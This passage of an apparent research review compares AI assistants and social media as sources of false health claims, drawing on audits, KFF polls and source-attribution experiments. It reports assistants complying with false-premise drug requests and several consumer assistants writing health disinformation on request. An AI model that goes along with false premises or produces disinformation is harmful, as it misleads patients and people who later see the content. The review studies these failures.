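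A false premise in a user's request can also lead an AI assistant to make false claims. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs relate to one another. The models complied up to 100% of the time, even though they had the knowledge to recognize that the requests made no sense. Reworded instructions and further training led the models to reject nearly all such requests. An audit that asks only neutral questions would miss these errors.

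### How models judge a claim's apparent source

People often ask AI assistants whether a claim they have seen elsewhere is true. In a *Lancet Digital Health* study led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, Mahmud Omar and colleagues used three sets of texts to test how well 20 language models handle such claims. For the first set, physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a collection of real hospital discharge notes. The second consisted of 140 health myths that physicians had picked from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third consisted of 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written or checked. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed account of the method, the basic prompt was an instruction to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. A model failed if it accepted the false claim.

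Reports differ on the size of the test. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, a repost of a *Lancet* commentary, gives 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, as do the more detailed accounts of the paper. Mount Sinai's own press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives more than a million prompts and nine models. The Reuters story in Khaleej Times gives 20 models but only "more than 1 million" prompts.

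Overall, the models accepted the fabricated claim about 32% of the time. They accepted 46% of the claims in hospital notes and 9% of those from Reddit. The notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims, although Live Science reported that the same claim was accepted more often in clinical language. One note advised cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, which sounds like plausible medical advice. One Reddit myth was that putting garlic in the rectum boosts the immune system. Some of the 37-point difference must come from how absurd the claims were.

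The study also includes a fairer test, in which the researchers kept the claim the same and changed the argument around it. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the example of a prompt adding that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed the statement. Such appeals to authority made models more likely to accept false claims in the hospital notes and written scenarios, but made no material difference to the Reddit myths. Adding that many people agreed with the claim lowered overall acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight.

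Hovland and Weiss found much the same in their students, who moved further towards an article's position when its stated source was credible. A model has no memory of trusting a family doctor and has presumably learned from its training text that clinical prose is usually right, but the result for a user is similar. An assistant is a fairly good filter for the mother's video about her son's injection if the parent describes it in everyday words. It is a weaker filter for a false claim written in the style of a clinic's letter, as a supplement company might write it.

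GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the fabricated claims, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion typically stayed below 25%. Models specially trained for medicine did worse than general ones. The models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The size trend gives some reason to expect lower rates from today's larger assistants, but the study did not test them. Omar has suggested that developers use his team's dataset to check whether the rate falls in the next generation of models.

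### Assistants that write false claims on request

People can also use AI assistants to write health disinformation. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) asked six assistants to produce disinformation on six health topics over four days in November 2025. Each assistant received 90 requests. Two reviewers counted a response as disinformation only if it presented a false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.

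ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5) complied with none of the requests. Grok (Grok 4) complied with 60%, Gemini (3.0 Pro) with 64%, Copilot (GPT-5) with 67% and Meta AI (Llama 4) with 73%. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran versions of GPT-5, so the difference between them is probably largely due to the safeguards each company added. Newer models do not always refuse more. On the one type of request that the team could compare with a 2023 test, ChatGPT and Gemini improved, while Copilot went from refusing every request to fulfilling almost half.

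People who ask for a false article know that it is false, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary users. The article may mislead people who later see it in a feed. Science Feedback found that AI had generated 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube, with health the largest topic on both. Some of the videos showed AI-generated figures posing as medical professionals. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated false posts carried a visible label. An assistant with weak safeguards therefore adds to the error rate of social media, even if it answers patients accurately.

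### False claims per week

Which channel exposes people to more false health claims depends on how much health content they see on each, as well as on the error rates. Suppose someone scrolls past 700 posts a week, 2% of the posts are about health, and 15% of those are false. That person sees about two false health posts a week. If they also ask an assistant three health questions a week and 18% of the answers contain an error, they get about one false claim from the assistant every two weeks. But if only 0.5% of the posts are about health, the feed also supplies about one every two weeks. All of these numbers are illustrative, and the audits measure neither the share of health posts in a typical feed nor the number of health questions a typical user asks.

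The available usage figures do not show how often each channel supplies false health claims. Live Science reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT medical questions. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, health is among the top five uses of Microsoft Copilot but makes up only about 0.55% of two million conversations in public chat data. KFF found that similar shares of Americans use each channel for health at least monthly, but this does not show how many claims they see there.

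Researchers counting false claims would also have to decide how to account for attention, since a user may look at a false post for two seconds and read an assistant's answer for two minutes. Whether either changes the user's beliefs is a separate question. To compare the channels directly, they would need the same volunteers to record both their feeds and their chats for a week, and the same fact-checkers to rate every health claim in the recordings.

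## Exposure to false posts and the beliefs of frequent users

People may see false health posts without believing them. To test whether exposure changes belief, some researchers show people false posts and measure what they think or intend before and after. Others survey large samples about their habits and beliefs and look for a link. Experiments can establish cause, but most last a few minutes. Surveys can capture the effects of years of ordinary use, though any link they find may be a selection effect. The main experiments used posts and headlines and had no group that got the same claims from a chatbot, so which channel misleads people more can only be inferred from them. KFF asked the same people about both channels in its poll on vaccine myths, but the poll was not an experiment.

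### Experiments with false posts

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba et al., 2021) describes a randomised trial with about 4,000 adults in Britain and about as many in the United States. Most participants saw five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines, and a comparison group saw factual information. All participants said how willing they were to take a vaccine, both before and after seeing the material. Relative to the comparison group, the share of the misinformation group who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 points in the US.

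Because the comparison group read factual posts, the six-point difference combines any harm from the false posts with any benefit from the true ones. Someone who stops saying "definitely" may still get vaccinated. The trial ran in September 2020, before either country had approved a vaccine, when many people had not yet made up their minds. Five false posts would probably change opinions about the measles vaccine less, because most parents formed theirs years ago.

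The American Psychological Association reviewed this trial and similar experiments in its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, and concluded that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. The results varied. In one experiment, people who read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory said they were less likely to immunise a fictitious child against a new disease. In another, a COVID-19 conspiracy theory made people less willing to keep their distance from others but had much less effect on their willingness to socialise safely. In a third, false information slightly reduced intentions to vaccinate but did not change other intentions.

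Most of these experiments measured what people intended to do. *The gateway (mis)belief model* measured beliefs, though about climate change. Participants read a message about the scientific consensus, and some then saw misinformation. Those who saw misinformation rated the consensus lower on average than those who did not, at about 83 against 90 in the first experiment and 63 against 72 in the second. Belief that climate change is happening fell much less, and in the first experiment the changes in worry and in support for action were small enough to be due to chance. If health works the same way, false posts will more easily persuade people that doctors disagree about vaccines than turn them against vaccination. This would be relevant to the autism myth, which is usually a claim about what scientists have proved.

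All of these participants had to look at material they might have scrolled past in a feed, so the experiments could overstate the effect of one post. The experiments could also understate the effect of regular use, because participants saw each post once and a feed can show the same claim for years.

### Small effects and large audiences

A post that persuades few of the people who see it can still matter if enough people see it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much such posts affected COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They reasoned that content affects behavior at scale only if it is both widely seen and persuasive.

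The researchers began with randomised experiments on a total of 18,725 people. Participants read headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories, including known misinformation and mainstream news, and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the same headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the university's account of the work, the rating that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health. This held whether or not the headline was true.

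The team then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that Facebook users viewed widely from January to March 2021. Facebook supplied the number of views for each link. The impact of a group of links is

impact per user = (effect per view × number of views) / number of users

*Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives enough figures to check the estimated effect of false content on vaccination intentions. Headlines with false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million US users. Multiplying 1.5 by 8.7 and dividing by 233 gives 0.06 points per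 user, close to the published 0.05.

Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did. Each view had a smaller effect, but there were hundreds of millions of views. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Even if its headline had lowered intentions by only 0.3 points per view, a fifth as much as the false headlines did, it would have lowered them by 0.07 points per user, more than all the flagged misinformation did.

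The body of the *Tribune* article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never open the stories they scroll past. Because the headline was not false, a fact-checker counting health misinformation would have left it out. This limits what the audits of posts can show. Science Feedback's main figures left out posts that support a misleading narrative without making a false statement, and Allen and colleagues' results suggest that such posts can do much of the harm.

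The estimate of 2.28 points depends on strong assumptions. Participants reported their intentions soon after reading a headline, and the effect may fade within days. Weighting each link by its views also assumes that a user's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. MIT Sloan reports that, in an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content. The ranking of the two kinds of content is more certain than that number, because a 46-fold difference would remain even if there were large errors in the effect per view.

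The same formula applies to AI assistants. Each answer reaches one person, but a model that makes the same mistake for everyone who asks a common question could also spread that mistake to many people. To estimate the impact, researchers would need to know how many users received the wrong answer, which only the companies can count.

### Evidence from ordinary feeds

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* reports that in early 2021, the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in a US county shared predicted changes in the county's vaccine hesitancy two to six days later. This timing is consistent with the posts causing the hesitancy. But an alarming news story could have prompted people to post at once and made their neighbours hesitant a few days later, even if the posts had little effect.

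Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) tested accurate posts rather than false ones in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*. They ran 48 field quasi-experiments, using Instagram ads to show verified facts to people who do not follow the news, on topics including COVID-19 vaccines, climate change, media literacy and elections. The ads made people's beliefs more accurate. Brief posts in a real feed can therefore change what people believe, at least when the posts are true and the audience knows little about the subject. False posts probably have some effect on the same audience too.

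### Vaccine myths among weekly users

In its May 2026 poll, KFF also asked US adults whether four false claims about vaccines were true. One was that research has proved that MMR vaccines, which protect against measles, mumps and rubella, cause autism. Two-thirds had heard this claim, and 26% thought it was definitely (4%) or probably (22%) true. Most of that 26% were therefore only leaning towards believing it, and might change their minds.

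People who often went to social media or AI for health information were more likely to believe false health claims. So were people without a doctor or other provider they trusted to answer their health questions, according to KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider Are More Likely to Endorse* (2026).

| Groups compared | Say the MMR and autism claim is probably or definitely true | Gap |
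|---|---|---|
| Use social media for health at least weekly / never | 37% / 16% | 21 points |
| Use AI for health at least weekly / never | 35% / 20% | 15 points |
| Have no trusted provider / have one | 39% / 24% | 15 points |

The gap between weekly users and people who never use the channel is six points wider for social media than for AI, but this is weak evidence that social media misleads people more. Weekly users of the two channels gave nearly the same answers (37% for social media and 35% for AI), and most of the six points comes from the people who never use each channel (16% and 20%). KFF does not publish margins of error for these groups, but the sample had roughly 650 weekly social media users and 500 weekly AI users, and KFF's margins for groups of that size are about five or six points. A six-point difference between two gaps could easily be chance.

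The groups also overlap, since many people use both channels. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of weekly social media users believe the myth, that 20% of everyone else does, and that using AI makes no difference to belief. If 60% of weekly AI users are also weekly social media users, compared with 15% of people who never use AI, then 32% of weekly AI users will believe the myth, compared with 23% of people who never use AI. The poll would show a nine-point gap even though AI had no effect. KFF does not list use of the other channel among the factors it controlled for, so its results could include a gap of this kind. It would be more informative to compare people who use both channels, only social media, only AI, and neither.

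Weekly social media users were more likely than people who never use it for health to endorse each of the other myths. Among AI users, KFF reports this link only for the claims about measles vaccines and the claim that mRNA vaccines alter DNA, not for the claim that more people have died from COVID-19 vaccines than from the virus.

Frequent users are also less certain. KFF grouped people by their answers to all four claims. It put 31% of adults in a "mixed middle" because they gave a mixture of true and false answers and said "probably" at least half the time. This group included 41% of weekly social media users and 21% of people who never use social media for health. The difference was smaller for AI use. Seeing a doctor's video followed by a wellness influencer's could leave people unsure, but people who are already unsure also have more reason to look things up.

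In a 2025 poll, KFF found that even people who never use social media for health information had seen health content there in the past month, most often about weight loss, diet and nutrition. If people in the "never" groups pick up myths from posts they did not look for, social media accounts for some of the 16% as well as some of the 37%, and the gap between the two figures is smaller than it would be in a comparison with people who see no posts.

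Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine for their children, 57% thought the autism claim was true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept their children up to date. Parents may skip a vaccine because they believe the claim, or come to believe it because it justifies a choice they have already made.

### Why frequent users might believe more

KFF found that the links between frequent use and belief in vaccine myths remained after it controlled for factors like age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. A weekly user is more likely to believe the myths than a person of similar age, race, schooling and party who never uses the channel. The links therefore cannot be explained simply by young people or people without degrees using social media more and believing more myths.

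KFF's poll does not show that the channel caused the belief. It asked about use and belief in the same interview, so it cannot establish which came first. Statistical controls also account only for characteristics the pollster measured. Two mothers who match on every characteristic KFF controlled for can still differ in whether they have a child with autism, how they feel about drug companies, or how a doctor treated them during a pregnancy. Any of these could affect both where they look for information and what they believe.

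One explanation is that people learn the myth from the channel. If so, they should believe it more after they start using the channel than they did before, and the effect should be larger where more of the content is false. The experiments support this for social media feeds, since false posts and alarming headlines do shift beliefs slightly. It fits AI less well. Tiller and colleagues found in their audit that assistants did better on vaccines and cancer than on other subjects, and an assistant that usually rejects the autism claim is unlikely to have taught it to many users. Yet weekly AI users were 15 points more likely to believe it. If a gap that large can exist for a channel that mostly gives the right answer, a good part of the 21-point gap for social media may also have another cause. This argument is not conclusive, because a user could still get a wrong answer by asking a leading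 question.

KFF's polls are too imprecise to test whether weekly use of AI for health raises belief in the autism claim. Weekly use rose from 13% of adults in June 2024 to 20% in May 2026, while belief in the claim went from 24% in January 2025 to 26%. But even if weekly use raised a person's chance of believing the claim by the full 15 points, a seven-point rise in use would raise belief among all adults by only about one point, which a poll with a three-point margin of error cannot detect. Among other myths, belief that mRNA vaccines can change DNA fell from 30% to 24% in about a year, while belief that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus rose from 20% to 27% in three years.

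If doubters seek out the channel, the gap in beliefs between frequent users and others should exist before anyone starts using it, and changing what the channel supplies should do little to close that gap. Guess, Nyhan and O'Keeffe (2020) linked survey answers to the same people's browsing records in seven nationally representative US samples from late 2016 to early 2019. Vaccine-sceptical pages made up 7.5% of visits to vaccine-related pages, and about 18.5% of people saw one in a year. People with less favourable attitudes to vaccines were more likely to see them. Visits to sceptical pages were associated with using webmail and, to a lesser extent, Facebook, while using Google was associated with going on to pages that were not sceptical. Asking a chatbot a question is more like using a search engine than scrolling, which is a reason to expect less selection of sceptical material in chat,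 though the study predates today's assistants.

Attempts to change what doubters see have had little success. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared engagement before and after Facebook began to remove vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall, and the remaining content became more misinformative and more politically polarised. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports a field experiment on X with people who followed popular accounts that had shared many false health stories. Researchers asked some of them to follow a health institution and others to follow a health influencer, but the participants did not change whom they followed. Demand for sceptical content seems to persist despite the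 removal of posts and requests to follow other accounts, although neither study measured what people believed.

**Distrust of doctors may explain both the use of these channels and the belief in false claims.** People who do not trust their doctor, or do not have one, may be more likely to turn to Facebook or ChatGPT and also more open to claims that doctors reject. If so, the gap in belief between frequent users and people who never use a channel should shrink among people who trust doctors equally, and regaining someone's trust should weaken the belief even if they keep using the channel. KFF's figures on trusted providers fit this explanation. Among people without a trusted provider, 46% thought the claim about COVID-19 deaths was true, against 24% of those with one. This link remained when KFF controlled for insurance coverage, age, race, education and party, so being unable to afford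 a doctor does not fully explain it. KFF adds that people may lack a trusted provider because they have little trust in doctors generally.

But lacking a trusted provider, as KFF measured it, can explain less than half of the gap in belief between people who use social media for health every week and people who never do. Only 16% of adults lack a trusted provider, while 26% are weekly users. Even if everyone without a trusted provider were a weekly user, they would make up about 62% of weekly users. If belief depended only on having a trusted provider, about 33% of weekly users would then believe the autism myth, compared with 24% of people who never use social media for health. The gap would be nine points, but KFF found 21. The real overlap must be smaller, so this cause should explain even less. However, a yes-or-no question about one's own provider is a crude measure of distrust, because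 someone can like their family doctor and think that the health agencies are lying.

All three processes can work on the same person. A mother who distrusts doctors because she felt that a paediatrician had dismissed her might join a Facebook group for parents with similar doubts and learn several new claims there. To separate the processes, researchers would have to question people before they start using a channel and again some months later, or pay a random half of a channel's users to stop using it.

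My reading of the numbers is not the only possible one, but the experimental effects look too small to account for the whole gap.

In the trial by Loomba and colleagues, five false posts lowered intentions to vaccinate by about six points. Three months of vaccine-sceptical links on Facebook lowered them by an estimated two. Years of weekly use could have a larger effect, but selection and distrust probably account for much of the 21-point difference.

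### How often people check what they read

A false claim does less harm if the reader checks it before acting. Among people who use social media for health at least occasionally, KFF found that 36% follow up with a doctor or other professional every time or most of the time to verify what they read, 35% consult another online source such as WebMD, and 21% check a government agency's website. In KFF's earlier poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health in the past year said they followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health said they followed up with a professional.

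The two KFF polls don't show whether AI users or social media users are more careful, because KFF asked social media users how often they check information for accuracy and asked AI users whether they had seen a doctor afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* sets the polls side by side, reporting that 42% of AI users never follow up and 64% of social media users often fail to. This makes AI users look more careful, but the 64% includes people who check some of the time or rarely. Only 10% of social media users said they never check, and comparing that figure with the 42% makes AI users look much less careful.

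Seeing a doctor afterwards also does not always serve as a check on a chatbot's answer. In a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults, over half of recent AI users said they research health questions before or after seeing a doctor (West Health, 2026). Some of them would have gone to the appointment regardless of the chatbot's answer.

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked the same questions about health information from social media and from chatbots. In May 2024 they surveyed 297 English speakers from several countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In the past year, 119 of them had used social media for health information and only 63 had used chatbots. Participants rated the two about equally for accuracy and trustworthiness, but 19.4% of chatbot users had cross-checked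 the information, compared with 36.4% of social media users. The advice was followed by 48.4% of chatbot users and 50% of social media users.

Yun and Bickmore describe chatbot users as more cautious, but this seems inconsistent with how few checked the advice. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice and 12 checked it, so at least 18 (29%) followed it without checking. The same subtraction for social media gives at least 16 of 119 (13%). Chatbot users were also about twice as likely to have used the channel to diagnose themselves (21% against 11%), and an unchecked error in a diagnosis can do more harm.

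The two groups also checked in different ways. Eight of the 24 descriptions of how people checked social media posts mentioned a health professional. None of the 16 descriptions for chatbots did, and they mostly mentioned a Google search or a reputable health website.

The chatbot sample is very small, and the 95% confidence interval around the 19.4% runs from about 11% to 31%. Some participants also belonged to both groups. People who take paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than most people, and the chatbots of May 2024 were less accurate than today's. The difference in checking is still the most direct evidence available, and it fits Nan's worry that people accept a fluent answer more readily than a post.

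Social media users may check more because they expect to find errors. In a 2024 national survey, reported in a *JAMA* research letter that KFF cites, 78% of users believed that health information on social media was false or misleading. However, 32% of uninsured people who use social media for health gave the lack of a regular provider or the cost of seeing one as a major reason, so many of them have no doctor to check with.

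## The same advice attributed to a person, an influencer or a chatbot

The people in KFF's polls chose their own channels and saw different claims in each, so the polls cannot separate the effect of a claim from the effect of its stated source. Experimenters can do this by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated source, as Hovland and Weiss did. Several teams have now included ChatGPT or another chatbot among the sources. Their experiments compare sources directly but provide only indirect evidence about channels, because most showed every group the advice in the same format and none let participants talk to a working chatbot.

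### One post under eight names

Li and Shi (2025), in *Who do we follow online?*, compared eight sources in one experiment. They recruited 810 people online and showed them a page that resembled a social media feed. They told each participant to imagine that the next message came from a parent, a friend, a work colleague, a doctor, a health influencer, a news agency, Wikipedia or an AI chatbot. Each participant then saw one of four posts about weight management, all under 100 words. Two of the posts took opposite sides on fasting for 16 hours a day, one recommended morning exercise and one advised against evening exercise. Li and Shi chose these subjects because people often see conflicting advice about them online, so the experiment did not test plainly false claims.

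Participants then chose one of four statements, ranging from refusing the advice to taking it, and Li and Shi compared the shares who intended to comply. They classed parents, friends, colleagues, doctors, influencers and news agencies as identifiable sources, because readers know who is speaking. Wikipedia and chatbots combine text from many writers, so readers see no single author. Intended compliance was 13 percentage points higher for the identifiable sources, or 17 points after adjusting for participants' demographics, habits and health. Among the identifiable sources, it was 11 to 16 points higher for parents, friends and colleagues than for doctors, influencers and news agencies, depending on the adjustments.

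These figures imply that chatbots trailed mainly behind family and friends. If the eight groups were the same size, identifiable sources led by 16 points on average, and close contacts were 15 points ahead of professionals, then close contacts led chatbots and Wikipedia by about 24 points, and professionals led them by only about 8 or 9. With roughly 300 people in the professional groups and 200 in the chatbot and Wikipedia groups, the margin of error on that smaller gap is about nine points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people prefer advice from someone close to them, but weak evidence that they prefer a doctor or an influencer to a chatbot.

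Li and Shi's main results also combine influencers with doctors and news agencies, so they don't show how a health influencer compares with ChatGPT, which would be the most useful comparison here. Doctors may have scored well and influencers badly, or the reverse. Li and Shi acknowledge a similar problem with combining chatbots and Wikipedia, as readers may view an encyclopedia with references differently from a program that answers questions.

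Participants only imagined the source. Someone who imagines a message from a parent can draw on years of experience, while someone who has never used a chatbot has little experience to draw on. Chatbots also rarely post in feeds, and some participants may have rated the advice lower because the situation seemed odd. In real life, people usually ask a chatbot for advice, and they may be more willing to follow an answer they asked for.

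### Credibility and reactance

Li and Shi also tested two explanations for why the source mattered. Source credibility theory, which grew out of Hovland's work, predicts that people follow sources they find credible. The persuasion knowledge model assumes that people learn to recognise attempts to influence them. When they notice one, they may feel psychological reactance, a defensive irritation at being pushed. Li and Shi measured reactance by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The health message tries to manipulate me."

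They then used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a source into the parts that pass through a measured reaction and a part that does not. For credibility, the calculation is

indirect effect = (effect of the source on credibility) × (effect of credibility on compliance)

| Comparison | Total lead | Through credibility | Through lower reactance | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close contacts over professionals | 15.8 points | 2.7 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
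| Identifiable sources over chatbots and Wikipedia | 16.6 points | 3.6 | No reliable effect | 13.5 |

The parts do not add up exactly, presumably because the model also included small paths through attention and comprehension. Lower reactance accounts for the largest measured share of the lead friends and family had over professionals. A post about fasting may feel more like an order when it comes from a doctor than when it comes from a friend.

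Under the persuasion knowledge model, chatbots might also have an advantage, because readers who see no obvious motive to persuade might feel less pressure than they would from an influencer with something to sell. Li and Shi found no sign of this. In their study, credibility accounted for only about a fifth of the lead that identifiable sources had over chatbots and Wikipedia, leaving most of it unexplained.

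Li and Shi randomised the names but not participants' reactions to them, so the mediation figures are less certain than the overall effects. A participant who already wanted to try fasting might have rated any source that recommended it as more credible and less pushy, in which case liking the advice would have caused the favourable rating rather than the reverse. The advantage of close contacts over professionals was 29 points larger among participants whose routines already matched the advice than among the others. People may be especially willing to listen to a friend who recommends what they already do.

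The result suggests that feeds have an advantage over chatbots in making false claims persuasive, for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A stranger's video about vaccines often reaches a parent because a friend has shared it. Kang and colleagues found that readers with little at stake rely mostly on the nearest source, which here is the friend. A private chatbot answer reaches other people only if the user copies it out and shares it. But Li and Shi measured people's intentions about exercise and fasting, and a parent might want more than a friend's word before refusing a vaccine.

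### Chatbots against doctors, nurses and scientists

Four other teams compared chatbots with human experts. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges, each with a patient's question and one answer, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers told some participants that a doctor had written the answers, some that an AI-supported chatbot had, and some that a doctor and AI had worked together. The last description was true of all the answers, because the team had generated them with ChatGPT 3.5 and a doctor had checked the edited versions.

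Landrum and colleagues showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice. The adviser was a registered nurse called Nurse Dobson, an "AI nurse" that the researchers described as trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Every participant read about three decisions: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to have children later.

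In Germany, researchers asked 1,059 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Some participants read answers from a chatbot called ChatAI, and others read equivalent answers from a professor. In another German experiment, Beckmann, Link and Bachl gave 1,029 people the same argument for flu vaccination, written by public health experts (*ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*). One group saw it attributed to ChatGPT, another to the country's Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO), and a third to both, while a fourth saw no name.

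The table shows the main results as Cohen's d, with positive numbers meaning that readers rated the human expert higher than the chatbot. The figures for the advice in Landrum's experiment and for the flu argument are estimates from published standard errors and confidence intervals. The sunscreen figures come from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Human expert | What readers rated | Expert's lead over the chatbot (d) |
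|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Doctor | Reliability of the advice | 0.28 |
| Reis and colleagues, second experiment | Doctor | Willingness to follow the advice | At least 0.31 |
| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse | Credibility of the advice | About 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Landrum and colleagues | Nurse | Competence of the source | 0.58 over the AI nurse |
| Sunscreen experiment | Professor | Credibility of the information | About 0.3 |
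| Sunscreen experiment | Professor | Trustworthiness of the source | About 0.5 |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Vaccination committee | Strength of the argument | About 0.4 |

The expert scores highest in every row, but not by much. The gaps are larger in ratings of the source than in ratings of the advice. People can apparently have doubts about a chatbot and still think its answer is right. Landrum's participants rated both AI sources above the midpoint of the scale for competence, at 4.8 and 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the nurse.

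None of these results fits the machine heuristic, at least as a description of the average reader. The German participants rated the professor as more objective than the chatbot, and that difference statistically accounted for almost all of the gap in credibility. Contrary to what Landrum and colleagues expected, people did not see less political bias in advice about egg freezing when it came from AI. The "AI nurse" did no better overall than ChatGPT, although the results differed for people sceptical of doctors.

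Naming an expert alongside the AI did not help much. Reis and colleagues found that people rated advice from a doctor working with AI about as reliable and empathetic as advice from AI alone. Readers also found the flu argument weaker when it was credited to both STIKO and ChatGPT than when it was credited to STIKO alone. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found a similar loss of credibility when they added a note about AI to real posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

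Reis and colleagues came closest to measuring behavior. At the end of their second experiment, they offered participants a fictitious link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the chatbot group, 18.5% saved the link, compared with 19.3% in the doctor group and 22.9% in the group that read about a doctor working with AI. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Saving a link takes one click and may show only curiosity, but the result gives reason not to assume that people will avoid a chatbot because they rate it slightly lower.

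The leads in the table may also be larger than in everyday life. Landrum and colleagues excluded people who could not say who had given the advice, as did Reis and colleagues in their second experiment and Beckmann and colleagues, who excluded 130 people. This is reasonable for studying how people react to a source they have noticed, but many readers outside an experiment do not notice the source.

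### What a conversational format adds

The sunscreen experiment also varied the format. Half the participants saw the whole text at once under structured headings, and the other half watched a chat appear one message at a time, with typing indicators. Participants rated both the professor and the chatbot as more objective and more trustworthy in the chat version, and the information as more credible. The researchers had expected the chat version to make the chatbot seem more human and therefore less objective.

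With the content held constant, the chat format raised perceived objectivity about as much as the professor's name did (standardised coefficients of 0.19 and 0.18). A chatbot may lose some credibility because of its name and regain some because of its format. The same may happen when the information is wrong, since conversational formats also made false claims seem more credible in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's experiment.

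The sunscreen result has limits. Participants watched a conversation between other people and could not ask questions. Most did not consider nanoparticles an important subject, and the information was correct. The researchers suggest that readers may associate quick replies with honesty, because a person who answers at once has less time to make something up. That explanation is untested, and it hardly applies to a chatbot, which can make up a reference as quickly as it can cite a real one.

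An earlier experiment by the same team tested whether a warning would make people more careful. In October 2023, 508 German adults read the sunscreen conversation, and half of them first saw a notice saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and possibly poor. The notice made almost no difference to their ratings. More than half incorrectly answered a question about whether they had seen this information, but the result was the same among those who answered correctly. Participants' existing opinions of chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the notice did.

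### How much the words matter

Landrum and colleagues varied the advice as well as the adviser. For the first two problems, some participants read conversations that gave intuitive advice, such as eating less saturated fat to lower cholesterol or going straight to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but surprising. For cholesterol, it allowed full-fat dairy and recommended fewer carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, it recommended treating acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

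On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the intuitive advice an average credibility of 3.46 and the surprising advice 3.12. Advice attributed to the nurse averaged 3.53, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. Intuitive advice therefore gained about as much credibility over surprising advice (0.34) as the nurse did over the two AI sources (0.32 and 0.40). Intuitiveness made more difference than the source when participants said, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should take the advice. The intuitive version led by 0.28, and the nurse led the two AI sources by about 0.15.

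The penalty for surprising advice was more than twice as large for chest discomfort (0.48) as for cholesterol (0.20). Participants may have been sensible to resist a suggestion that someone with chest discomfort should stay at home. But the same habit could lead people to reject correct advice because it conflicts with what they already think, or to accept false claims that sound like common sense. The mother's story about her son's injection, for example, is easier to accept than the explanation that signs of autism often appear at that age anyway.

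Source and intuitiveness did not interact, so surprising advice lost about as much credibility when attributed to a nurse as when attributed to the AI sources.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* describes a study in which 142 people read answers written by either a health professional or a language model. The researchers labeled each answer as human or AI regardless of who had written it, and participants did not know that some labels were wrong. Participants trusted the language model's answers more than the professional's, but they also trusted answers labeled as human more than those labeled as AI. A laboratory experiment with 40 people, which also recorded eye movements and heart rate, supported both findings.

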